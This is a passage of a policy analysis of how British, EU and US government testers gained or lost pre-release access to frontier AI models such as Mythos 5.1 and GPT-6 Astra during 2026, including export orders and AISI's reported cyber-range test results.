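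There were also political reasons to negotiate. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported in December that formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI could increase tensions with Washington. A request for Mythos while US export restrictions applied would have subjected Anthropic to conflicting demands from the EU and the US. It would probably have obeyed the American order, since it is based in the United States and breaching export controls could be more serious for it than a dispute with Brussels.

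### Britain and Mythos 5.1

AISI had tested Anthropic's models before release until Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" (Stan). This suggests the government had some say over who got the model, but not that it had forbidden Anthropic to share it. British officials told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies (ITPro).

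News followed about three weeks later that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. A British official told Bloomberg that Politico's report of the request was accurate (Stan). Unlike the June order, the request does not appear to have been legally binding, but Politico reported that Anthropic seemed to be complying.

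The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. This concern has some merit. A model that finds flaws in widely used software will find them in American hospitals and power stations, and each additional tester adds to the risk that the model or its discoveries could leak. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it limited Mythos to Glasswing partners in April.

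This justifies a head start for the people fixing the flaws, but is less convincing as a reason to exclude testers altogether. AISI's tests could also reveal dangers that the American tests missed, which would help protect the same systems. A senior US official gave Politico another justification, that the developers are "American companies". Unlike the security argument, this would still apply after the government has secured its systems.

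On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind and American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report didn't explain the reversal, and the White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express). He didn't name all of them, and Google wasn't one of the companies in Politico's report, so his statement doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 or how long it had with the OpenAI and Anthropic models launched in September. Narayan was confident about future access, but warned that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed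 about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI was in a much stronger position than ENISA. It had a record of testing Anthropic's models, more experience with frontier models than most governments have, and formal but voluntary agreements with the main developers. It still lost access to a model within weeks of ENISA gaining access to its first. Good relations with a company help an evaluator only while the company is free to grant access.

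The same episode also counts in favour of voluntary access. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which Article 92 probably couldn't have achieved, and OpenAI offered the Commission a model before the Commission had any power to demand one. Companies can agree to tests much earlier than a regulator can order them. But voluntary access to one model doesn't guarantee access to the next, as ENISA found with Mythos 5.1.

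### November and December 2026

ENISA had not publicly reported results for either model by early December. It describes Mythos as a marked advance in its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity in the Union, but Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) mentions no ENISA tests in its account of the report. This isn't good evidence that a contract stopped ENISA from publishing results, because the report's threat rating covers the two years to July 2026, before the agency had Mythos 5, and ENISA was still evaluating the effect of AI before including it in the rating.

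Work by the AI Security Institute (AISI) from the same period shows what a tester can publish under suitable terms. On 1 December AISI released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. Both succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours for a test that had taken five months to build, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

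AISI called this a conservative estimate of what the models can do, and warned that it doesn't reflect how they perform with safeguards on. It plans to run the test on other companies' models. The results are useful to the EU, whose institutions are also targets. The Commission had recently suffered an AI-assisted cyberattack, according to the same report. But the EU can't choose which models AISI tests or ask it to check a particular European system.

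The US government's testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. If foreign testers have to wait for a CAISSI review, their access could depend on how quickly a small office can work, and they may never see its findings.

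EU digital ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December. Hungary had proposed compulsory independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies, and France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that safety was a matter only for the regions that develop the technology (Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*). Compulsory evaluators would no longer depend on a company's goodwill, but they would still need American cooperation, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and an export order like the one in June could keep a European evaluator away from the model. The ministers also called for an international agreement, which could address this if the United States signed it.
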